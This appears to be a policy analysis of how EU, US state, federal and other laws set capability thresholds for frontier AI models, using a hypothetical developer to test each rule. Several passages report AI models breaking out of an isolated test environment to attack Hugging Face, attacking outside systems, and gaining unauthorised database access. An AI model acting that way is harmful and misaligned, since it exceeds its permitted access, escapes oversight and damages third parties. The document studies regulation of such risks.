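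Rebuttal can correct false positives above 10^25, and designation can correct false negatives below it. Designation works less well because the Commission or its panel has to discover a false negative from outside the company, whereas a company has an incentive to point out a false positive.

### The tiers that signatories must write

Once Heron is in the class, Northlight must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act describes these duties in general terms. A company can show that it complies by following the code of practice or by other means that the Commission finds adequate.

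In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Safety and Security chapter deals with capability. Each signatory writes a framework explaining how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. For each systemic risk it identifies, it must define "appropriate" risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, although it may add other criteria, such as a model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached.

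Four risks always need tiers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

For any other systemic risk, such as one to public mental health, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers don't suit it.

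Without the third condition, Heron could have passed every tier, leaving Northlight with no guidance in the framework for a more capable successor. Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with their reasons.

A signatory must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Northlight notified on 15 March, so its deadline is 12 April, when Heron is less than halfway through training. Northlight therefore has to write its tiers before anyone can know what the finished model will do.

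### What counts as measurable

The code's glossary has no entry for "measurable". Two invented tiers for cyberattacks show what the word plausibly requires:

> Tier A: The model gives meaningful help to a person planning a serious cyberattack.

> Tier B: The model completes a named 32-step attack on a simulated company network in at least 50 of 100 runs. For these runs, its safety training is removed and it has a standard set of hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens per run.

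Tier A should fail as a measurable tier because it describes a capability but no test. Two evaluators with identical results could disagree about whether the help was "meaningful". If Northlight wanted to release Heron, it could always decide that the help fell short.

Tier B should pass, because anyone with the model and the simulation could repeat the test and get an answer. The answer might still be a poor guide to real attacks, for the reasons given in the previous section. The code addresses this problem separately by requiring rigorous evaluations suited to the risk.

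A tier may not need a percentage. The code's examples of evaluation methods include human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. A tier could refer to the result of such a study if the framework described the participants, the task and what would count as a difference.

Now change the 50 in Tier B to 5, or to 95. Both versions are exactly as measurable as the original. With 5, Northlight would need safeguards for a model that rarely completes the attack. With 95, Heron could complete it nine times out of ten and still be below the tier. **The code requires a tier to be measurable, but it does not supply the cut-off.**

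The code is more specific about who might steal a model than about how dangerous the model can be. Signatories must protect their models from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, whom the glossary describes as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

A signatory can't pick just any figure, because its tiers must be "appropriate" and it must justify how they keep the risk acceptable. A framework whose only cyber tier was the 95 version would be hard to defend on either ground. But 40 and 60 could both be defensible, so two signatories could choose different figures.

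### From a tier to a decision

A signatory must also apply its tiers with a safety margin that allows for improvements after the test, weak elicitation and safeguards that someone might get around. If Northlight wants to be confident that Heron's true success rate is below 50%, it can accept at most 40 finished runs out of 100, for which the 95% Wilson interval extends to just under 50%. That ten-run margin covers only sampling error, so Northlight would need a larger one to allow for the problems the code lists.

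For each tier, the company must describe in general terms the safeguards a model will need once it reaches that tier. For Tier B, Northlight might promise to filter requests for attack code and give only vetted customers access to the full model. The code lists both kinds of measure as examples, but the company chooses the safeguards for each tier, just as it chooses the cut-off.

Reaching a tier doesn't by itself prohibit release. Northlight has to determine whether the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place, and may proceed only if it is. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw Heron as necessary, then improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

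This decision can be much less exact than the tier, because the code lets a company express its estimate of a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Northlight could count Heron's finished runs precisely and still base its conclusion on a judgement that no one else could reproduce.

The AI Office receives material for checking that judgement. It gets the full framework within five business days of the framework being confirmed, and normally gets a report on each model by the time of release. The report gives the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also explains how the company elicited and scored the model's performance, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public receives at most a summary of these documents.

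Signatories must update the report if new tools, further training or more computation during use materially change what the model can do. This partly answers Nguyen's objection that a model's capability changes over time. If Northlight makes such a change itself, it must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed version. The requirement is much less effective for an open model that other people modify.

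The code does contain one rule for comparing capabilities. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and skip some of the work, if the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the two models that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the code came out. Like the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, this rule compares a model with other models, not with a fixed level of danger.

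### Work towards classifying models by capability

Recital 111 calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and says the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks that strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. This is hard for a benchmark to do, because a mathematics test might predict general ability quite well but reveal little about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

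In an early question-and-answer page, the European Commission mentioned possible additional thresholds and promised more detail on how the AI Office would classify models. Its July 2025 guidelines still describe the same two routes, the compute presumption and designation (European Commission, 2025).

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, supplied experts for the guidelines and has published outside research on classification. One of these studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), concerns reach, which bears on the Act's other ground for designation, a model's impact. It would not give the Commission a capability cut-off, and it carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

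The AI Office has appointed Professor Abate as lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Abate's field is the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Abate could therefore help to design capability tests or to judge those designed by companies. Judging companies' tests is more urgent, because the code already depends on it.

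### What the Commission has asked since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

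The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. He describes supervision before then as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluating models and reducing systemic risks.

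Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor a model's use after release

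Her description does not cover where companies draw their tiers. The questions about outside evaluators come closest, because an evaluator with poor access may underestimate a model and place it in too low a tier.

TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said the safety requests had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. That is within the chairs' range of 5 to 15 providers, but it doesn't cover the whole class. She had told Euractiv that the Commission left out some companies it was already in close contact with. A separate set of requests dealt with copyright.

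The Commission also sent the companies guidance on carrying out external evaluations. Virkkunen said that models had become so advanced that they were increasingly difficult to assess, and that assessing them took expertise and enough time. If the guidance leads companies to test in similar ways, their results will be easier to compare, even though their cut-offs differ.

If a company's answers to these requests are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the Act, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* points out. On 11 September, a journalist asked whether the Act gave the Commission any means to respond to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that "in extreme cases" it could restrict, withdraw or recall models, according to Cornelißen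 (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

### Should companies choose their own level?

The best argument for the code's design is that providers have to set their risk tolerance in advance, so they can't adjust it just before a release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this argument while acknowledging that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Northlight, for example, wrote Tier B in April. If Heron finishes 60 runs out of 100 in June, with customers waiting, Northlight can't claim that it had always meant the threshold to be 70.

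CSET slightly overstates this. A signatory can change its framework at any time, so Northlight could raise Tier B to 70 in June. It would have to record the change and the reason for it in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The code makes it hard to move a cut-off quietly, and whether a company can move it at all depends on how the AI Office reacts.

There is also a case for leaving the numbers out of the code. The code acknowledges that finding the best methods for ensuring safety "remains an evolving challenge". If it had included a benchmark score in July 2025, companies might by now be working to a test that every new model passes. A developer also knows its own model and can choose a test suited to that model.

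The main criticism is that the company setting the level loses money if the level is low. Virkkunen sees a danger that competition will push companies to release products they haven't tested enough. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she adds that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Under the code, which is less strict, such a company may release the system if it concludes that its safeguards make the risk acceptable.

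A company could also satisfy much of the code on paper. METR (2025) published a safety framework template, based mainly on the code, that includes a section on risk tiers and leaves blanks for companies to fill in. METR warns that it doesn't believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that the template may not fully comply with the code. The AI Office might not accept a framework that merely fills in the blanks, but the template shows that a framework can follow much of the code's structure without guaranteeing much protection.

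Who sets the threshold therefore depends largely on whether the AI Office is willing and able to reject a company's justification. A company's signature on the code doesn't prevent the office from doing so, because the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. If the office tells Northlight that 50 runs out of 100 is too many and can defend a lower figure, Northlight's cut-off is only a proposal. But Northlight sets its own legal standard if the office checks only that there is a number and that the company followed its own procedure.

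## Laws that require a threshold without defining it, and countries that set none

California's SB 53 requires large developers to have capability thresholds. Unlike the EU code, it doesn't require the thresholds to be measurable, and no state agency approves them. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

### Which companies California's law covers

Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, would not be a "frontier model" in California, because Northlight trained it with 2 × 10^25 operations and the definition requires more than 10^26. But operations used in later work on the model count toward the total. If Northlight used another 9 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, Heron would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and come under the law.

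Unlike the EU, California can't designate a dangerous model that falls below its threshold, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. But tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) indicated that outsiders could hijack them, or talk them out of their safety rules, far more easily than they could with similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

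Suppose Northlight next trains a model called Osprey with 3 × 10^26 operations, after a year with $2 billion in group revenue. It is now a "large frontier developer" and has to write thresholds. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run intended to use that much compute, so Northlight qualifies before it finishes training Osprey.

A start-up with revenue of $100 million that trained the same model would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish a short report with each release and notify the state of serious incidents, but it would not have to set thresholds. The law's penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers, so the start-up would face no civil penalty under that clause if it ignored its duties.

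### What counts as a catastrophe

Northlight's thresholds must help it identify "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

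- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acts without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Testers can't use the 50 people and the $1 billion as cut-offs, because no test of a model can produce those figures. They can count the steps of a simulated attack that Osprey completes, but not the people a real one would injure. Northlight therefore has to work back from the harm to an ability it can test, as the official did in Gekker and colleagues' example, and the statute contains no guidance on how to do that.

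An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. The amendments merged that definition into the one for catastrophic risk, according to a September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law therefore lists harms and leaves each developer to decide which capabilities lead to them.

California's list is also narrower than it first appears. On its plain wording, the cyberattack item doesn't cover an experienced hacker who directs Osprey step by step, even if Osprey carries out most of the attack, because a human is supervising. The EU code's category of large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks applies with or without human supervision. The code also covers harmful manipulation of large populations, which California's list omits. Because California's list requires the harm to come from a single incident, a thousand separate frauds of $2 million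 each would not qualify, even though the losses would total $2 billion.

Another exclusion covers information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data). If Osprey only repeats what is in a chemistry textbook, Northlight can disregard that output. But Northlight can't disregard it by showing that a rival's foundation model gives the same help.

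### A vague threshold, a missed one and a changed one

Northlight must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer".

Suppose Northlight uses Tier A from the previous section, under which a model crosses the threshold if it gives "meaningful help" to a person planning a serious cyberattack. The Attorney General could argue that the document doesn't comply because it doesn't really describe how Northlight assesses the help. Northlight would reply that its safety team reads the test results and decides. The law doesn't specify how exact the description must be, so it is unclear who would win.

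Now suppose Northlight uses Tier B, under which a model crosses the threshold if it completes a simulated attack in at least 50 of 100 runs. In its framework, Northlight promises to give only vetted customers access to any model that crosses the threshold. Osprey completes the attack in 60 runs, and Northlight releases it to everyone. This is a clear failure to comply with its own framework, for which the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million. Under Tier A, the same release would be hard to challenge, because Northlight could say it had not considered the help meaningful.

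SB 53 therefore gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer Tier A, because the state can enforce a precise threshold but mostly can't enforce a vague one. The legislature is very unlikely to have wanted this, but it results from penalising companies for breaking their thresholds without requiring the thresholds to be clear.

Northlight could also miss the threshold by accident. If Osprey finished only 40 runs because of a poor harness, Northlight would probably still have complied with its framework, provided the framework didn't say which harness to use. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The statements might not be reasonable if the company tested carelessly, but they probably would be if it used ordinary methods and got a low result.

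With each release, Northlight must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents may report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

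In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that this is enough. It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. That seems right for the thresholds in particular, because an outsider who reads in a summary that Osprey finished 40 runs cannot tell whether it could have finished 60.

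The penalty is also small for companies of this size. If each week's delay costs Northlight $10 million in sales, the $1 million maximum equals the sales lost in about 17 hours. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a single release might count as several. But the law gives the Attorney General no power to stop the release.

Northlight would find it easier to raise its threshold from 50 runs to 70 than to break it. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. Because the deadline runs from the change, Northlight could apparently raise the threshold, release Osprey the next day and justify the change four weeks later. Signatories of the EU code must send a changed framework to the AI Office within five business days, and the office can question it.

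### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's models broke out of an isolated environment during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law.

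He is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). He also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

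Neither of these claims needs a capability threshold. To prove a public nuisance, Bonta has to show that OpenAI endangered the public, whether the company had placed its models above or below its own thresholds. A court order to change how the company works would also go well beyond a $1 million penalty. Bonta does accuse OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits.

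The incident also shows that a threshold check can come too late. The models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of them was a model OpenAI had never released. If a company checks its model against a threshold only before release, the check does not prevent harm during the testing it depends on.

SB 53 partly deals with this. A framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, and large developers send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But the public can't see these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law.

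### New York's version

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 and the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

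New York's sentence about thresholds is also nearly identical to California's. Under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a framework "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" its thresholds, while California's wording is only "describes" and "approaches". The words "in detail" would help a prosecutor against Tier A, because it is hard for a company to describe in detail how it assesses "meaningful help" without mentioning a test.

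How New York administers the RAISE Act could matter more than the Act's wording. The Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers pay for it. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an insurance publisher's guide to the Act, the office may adopt rules to implement it. The office could use those rules to require every framework to state the test, the harness and the number of runs for each threshold. A rule that set the threshold level itself would be harder to defend in court, because the Act leaves developers to define thresholds.

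The New York office also has a little more leverage in its routine dealings with companies. It must agree to the schedule on which a developer submits summaries of internal risk, whereas a developer in California can replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by informing the state in writing. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so a repeat offence could cost Northlight about as much as a two-day delay.

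### What an auditor can test

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it is the first state law to require developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audits begin in 2028 (Tam, *United States*, November 2026).

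An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law does not require them.

*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the Illinois law as a step from transparency to verification. The size of that step depends on the standards the auditor uses. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that someone else wrote, but an AI auditor who checks whether Northlight has followed its framework is using rules and thresholds that Northlight wrote.

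The table shows what such an auditor could establish about Osprey under each of the two invented tiers.

| Auditor's question | Tier A: "meaningful help" | Tier B: 50 of 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did Northlight assess the model before release? | Yes, from dated records | Yes, from dated records |
| Is the reported result correct? | Only whether staff had evidence for their judgement | Yes, by repeating the runs |
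| Did Northlight apply the safeguards it promised? | Yes, if it decided that the model had crossed the threshold | Yes |
| Is the threshold low enough? | Outside a compliance audit | Outside a compliance audit |

To repeat the runs, the auditor would need the simulation, a version of Osprey without its safety training and a budget of up to 10 billion tokens. It would be easier to read the original transcripts and check whether Northlight counted them correctly. This would catch a dishonest count but not a weak harness.

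An audit is still useful under Tier A, because it can reveal that the safety team never saw half the results, or that the team reached its conclusion after the marketing department had announced the release date. Auditors may also object to vague thresholds to protect themselves from having to certify compliance with wording that has no clear meaning. If enough of them refuse, companies will have a reason to write thresholds closer to Tier B, which would offset some of the incentive to be vague. There will be no evidence either way before 2028.

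Auditors can do this only if they can displease their clients without losing work. Rif Saurous of METR, which tests models for several developers, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the work continues (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). The remark is more persuasive because it comes from a testing organisation rather than a critic of one.

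### What California added in the autumn of 2026

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for "independent verification organizations", which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom also ordered state agencies to speed up work on both.

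The two laws affect a developer's thresholds differently. A registered auditor who assesses compliance has the same limits as the Illinois auditor, because compliance with SB 53 largely means following the company's own framework. An organisation that assesses safety could, in principle, conclude that Northlight's threshold is too high even if Northlight has followed it fully. Whether it does will depend on the criteria it must use and what the state does with its conclusions.

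On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts. The first is that the state, rather than companies themselves, should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Developers would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The standards could include capability thresholds, in which case California would no longer let developers choose the level.

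The panel also recommends licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that aren't independent or competent enough. It asks the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, which would prevent a company from rewarding a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

Another proposal would let the state limit the use of AI to design more AI. *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary by Wiblin that supports the plan, describes this as a cap on the computing power a company may devote to AI systems doing AI research. The state would then set a number itself, although the number would again measure compute. Wiblin stresses that none of the recommendations is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

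### Carnegie's assessment of the first year

The most detailed study of how SB 53 is working is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November by lead writer Scott Singer and twelve others. The title comes from the 2025 California report on frontier AI policy and describes the law's approach. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that government bodies can verify their claims.

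Ziosi and colleagues defend this as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce information that later laws can use. In the year since it passed, previously hypothetical risks have been documented. The report mentions models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and that gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

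The report leaves important questions about thresholds open. According to the report, the choices California makes at the start of implementation will shape its approach for years. These include which companies the policy should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The question of detail includes whether something like Tier A is good enough. Ten months after the duty began, companies still have no settled answer.

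The report's recommendations are mostly about verification. It argues that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also argues that the state needs a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The report regards SB 53 as a critical first step in regulation.

This assessment is friendly, and some of its writers have ties to the people they are assessing. Singer also co-wrote the 2025 California report that recommended the approach. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports. These ties give the writers unusual knowledge of the law and some reason to want it to succeed, so their agreement that California needs better verification carries some weight.

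### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places safety duties on the operators of very large AI systems but leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

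Unlike the EU's designation power, which can add models, the extra criteria can only remove models that are above the compute threshold. Osprey would meet the compute threshold, but someone would still have to judge whether its risks were broad and serious, and the decree sets no capability score for those terms. Operators of covered systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

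China sets numerical pass marks for the content of a model's answers, not for its capability. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of public services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment. TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, describes how to test such a service. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Unacceptable answers include ones that incite the overthrow of the state or discriminate against a group.

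A model highly skilled at hacking could pass this test by declining to discuss forbidden subjects, while a weak model could fail by discussing them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, does discuss dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. But the framework is guidance, and it doesn't specify a level of either at which legal duties begin.

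The United Kingdom tests AI models extensively, but no statute sets a level of capability at which a developer must do anything. AISI, whose results on Claude Mythos Preview appeared earlier, is part of a government department and tests models by agreement with their developers. Its results on Mythos Preview triggered no legal duty, and wouldn't have even if the model had completed every simulated attack on every attempt.

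Because testing is voluntary, no company's legal position depends on last year's version of the tests, so AISI can change its tasks, budgets and scoring whenever they stop being informative. However, a developer that dislikes the results can stop cooperating.

### Should the law leave the level open?

A legislature needs a test to write a capability threshold into law, and experts haven't agreed on one for the most serious risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a US governance proposal, makes this point about loss of control, self-improvement, and even cyber and weapons capabilities. The proposal would have had CAISI develop the methods later, with the companies it was measuring. In the meantime, several duties would have depended on an undefined term, "severe risk".

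The Institute also warns against expecting regulators to fill such gaps quickly. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later the government still had not settled which incidents count. A developer, by contrast, can publish a threshold one month and improve it the next, and SB 53 requires it to review its framework at least once a year.

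Some developers had also set thresholds voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with capability thresholds in their safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SB 53 made this practice compulsory for large developers. This is an improvement even if the thresholds are poor, because a large developer can no longer quietly abandon them when a competitor gets ahead.

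But METR also observes that only two of the policies, those of xAI and Magic, heavily emphasise quantitative benchmarks. Making existing practice compulsory therefore made mostly non-numerical thresholds compulsory. Even if developers know their models best, it doesn't follow that they should decide how much danger the public accepts. A factory's toxicologist doesn't usually set the limit for a chemical in the river, even though toxicologists know best how much of it harms fish.

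Northlight's expertise is a reason to let it choose the test, but not the level that triggers extra safeguards. Whether a model should get them when it succeeds in 10% of attacks or only at 50% depends on how much harm people will tolerate in exchange for a useful product, and Northlight knows no more about that than anyone else does.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that publication will press companies to strengthen weak thresholds. Customers, journalists and other governments can compare frameworks, and a legislature can later adopt the best one as a minimum. This only works if the published thresholds are clear enough to compare. Publication could also discourage exact thresholds, since the first company to write one takes on a legal risk that its vaguer competitors avoid.

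Someone could check who is right by comparing the frameworks that companies published before January 2026 with their later versions, and counting the thresholds that name a test and a result. If the count rises, disclosure is probably improving the thresholds. If companies are replacing numbers with vague descriptions, the penalty for breaking a framework is probably discouraging precision. The count would not be conclusive, because some companies might drop a number after the test behind it stopped being useful.

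A state could let developers set the level of each threshold but require them to specify its test, harness, token budget and scoring rule. The state then wouldn't have to decide how dangerous a 50% success rate is. Under such a requirement, Tier A would be unlawful and an Illinois auditor would have a test to repeat.

A state could also set the highest capability threshold developers may use for one or two of the worst risks, and let them choose stricter ones. For example, it might require weapons safeguards for any model that helps untrained people complete a specified laboratory task significantly more often than they would with the internet alone. Northlight could still apply the safeguards earlier or add thresholds for other risks. The state would have to choose the task and revise it when it stopped being a good indicator of danger. It would also have to decide whether to publish the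 task, because a detailed description of the hardest steps in making a weapon would help people trying to make one.

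## The United States federal government: a classified test

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on a classified test of hacking ability. If a model reaches the test's threshold, its developer can volunteer to show it to the government before release.

Before federal agencies had worked out the details of the system, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back another. These cases are the best public evidence of how voluntary the system is.

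### Section 3 in order

The text in the Federal Register gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August. Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps protect civilian networks.

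Section 3(a) requires them to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order doesn't define these capabilities or name a test. It also doesn't specify the harness, the token budget, the scoring rule or the number of runs, any of which can change whether a model reaches the threshold.

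Another open choice is whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against hacking requests. With the safeguards on, Mythos 5 could be above a threshold and Fable 5 below it, but the two should get about the same score if the testers remove the safeguards.

The order then assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA. The phrase could refer to the choice of threshold, the decision about each model, or both. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, take it to mean that the departments set the threshold and the Director applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as covering both, and objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake.

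Northlight, the hypothetical developer of Osprey, has the same double role in California, where it writes its own thresholds and decides whether Osprey has crossed them. But Northlight makes money if the threshold is high. The NSA has no product to sell, though it has a professional interest in seeing powerful hacking tools early.

Under section 3(b), the departments must work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies for the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

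If the answer to Northlight's question about Osprey is yes, and Northlight plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 June 2027, the government's access could start on 2 May. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes them as coming before public release. The public could wait longer, because the order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does.

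If the review delays Osprey by the full 30 days, Northlight loses about $43 million in sales, at the rate of $10 million a week used earlier. That is about 43 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Northlight could reduce the loss by letting the government start its review while Northlight is still running its own tests.

Thirty days may be too short for the evaluators. Theo Bearman, a researcher whom Rosen and O'Brien quote, notes that outside testers have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. He also wants the framework to specify what developers must do about the findings, since the order does not require them to do anything. Once a model reaches a tier, a signatory of the EU code has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, but designation under Section 3 only makes government access and a staged release possible.

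Under the order, early release to partners is meant to promote secure innovation and better protect critical infrastructure. A separate provision directs CISA to help federal agencies, local authorities and organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get covered models where appropriate. The designation is therefore partly a way to give defenders a powerful model before attackers have it.

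The order sets no criteria for choosing a trusted partner. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the choice could have significant competitive effects. A bank with early access could find and repair flaws in its software weeks before its rivals. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria based on what a partner does.

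### What the order excludes

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. If Northlight never contacts the NSA and releases Osprey to everyone, it doesn't violate the order.

Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the President could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, and that the order cites none. On this view, the President never had the power that Section 3(c) gives up.

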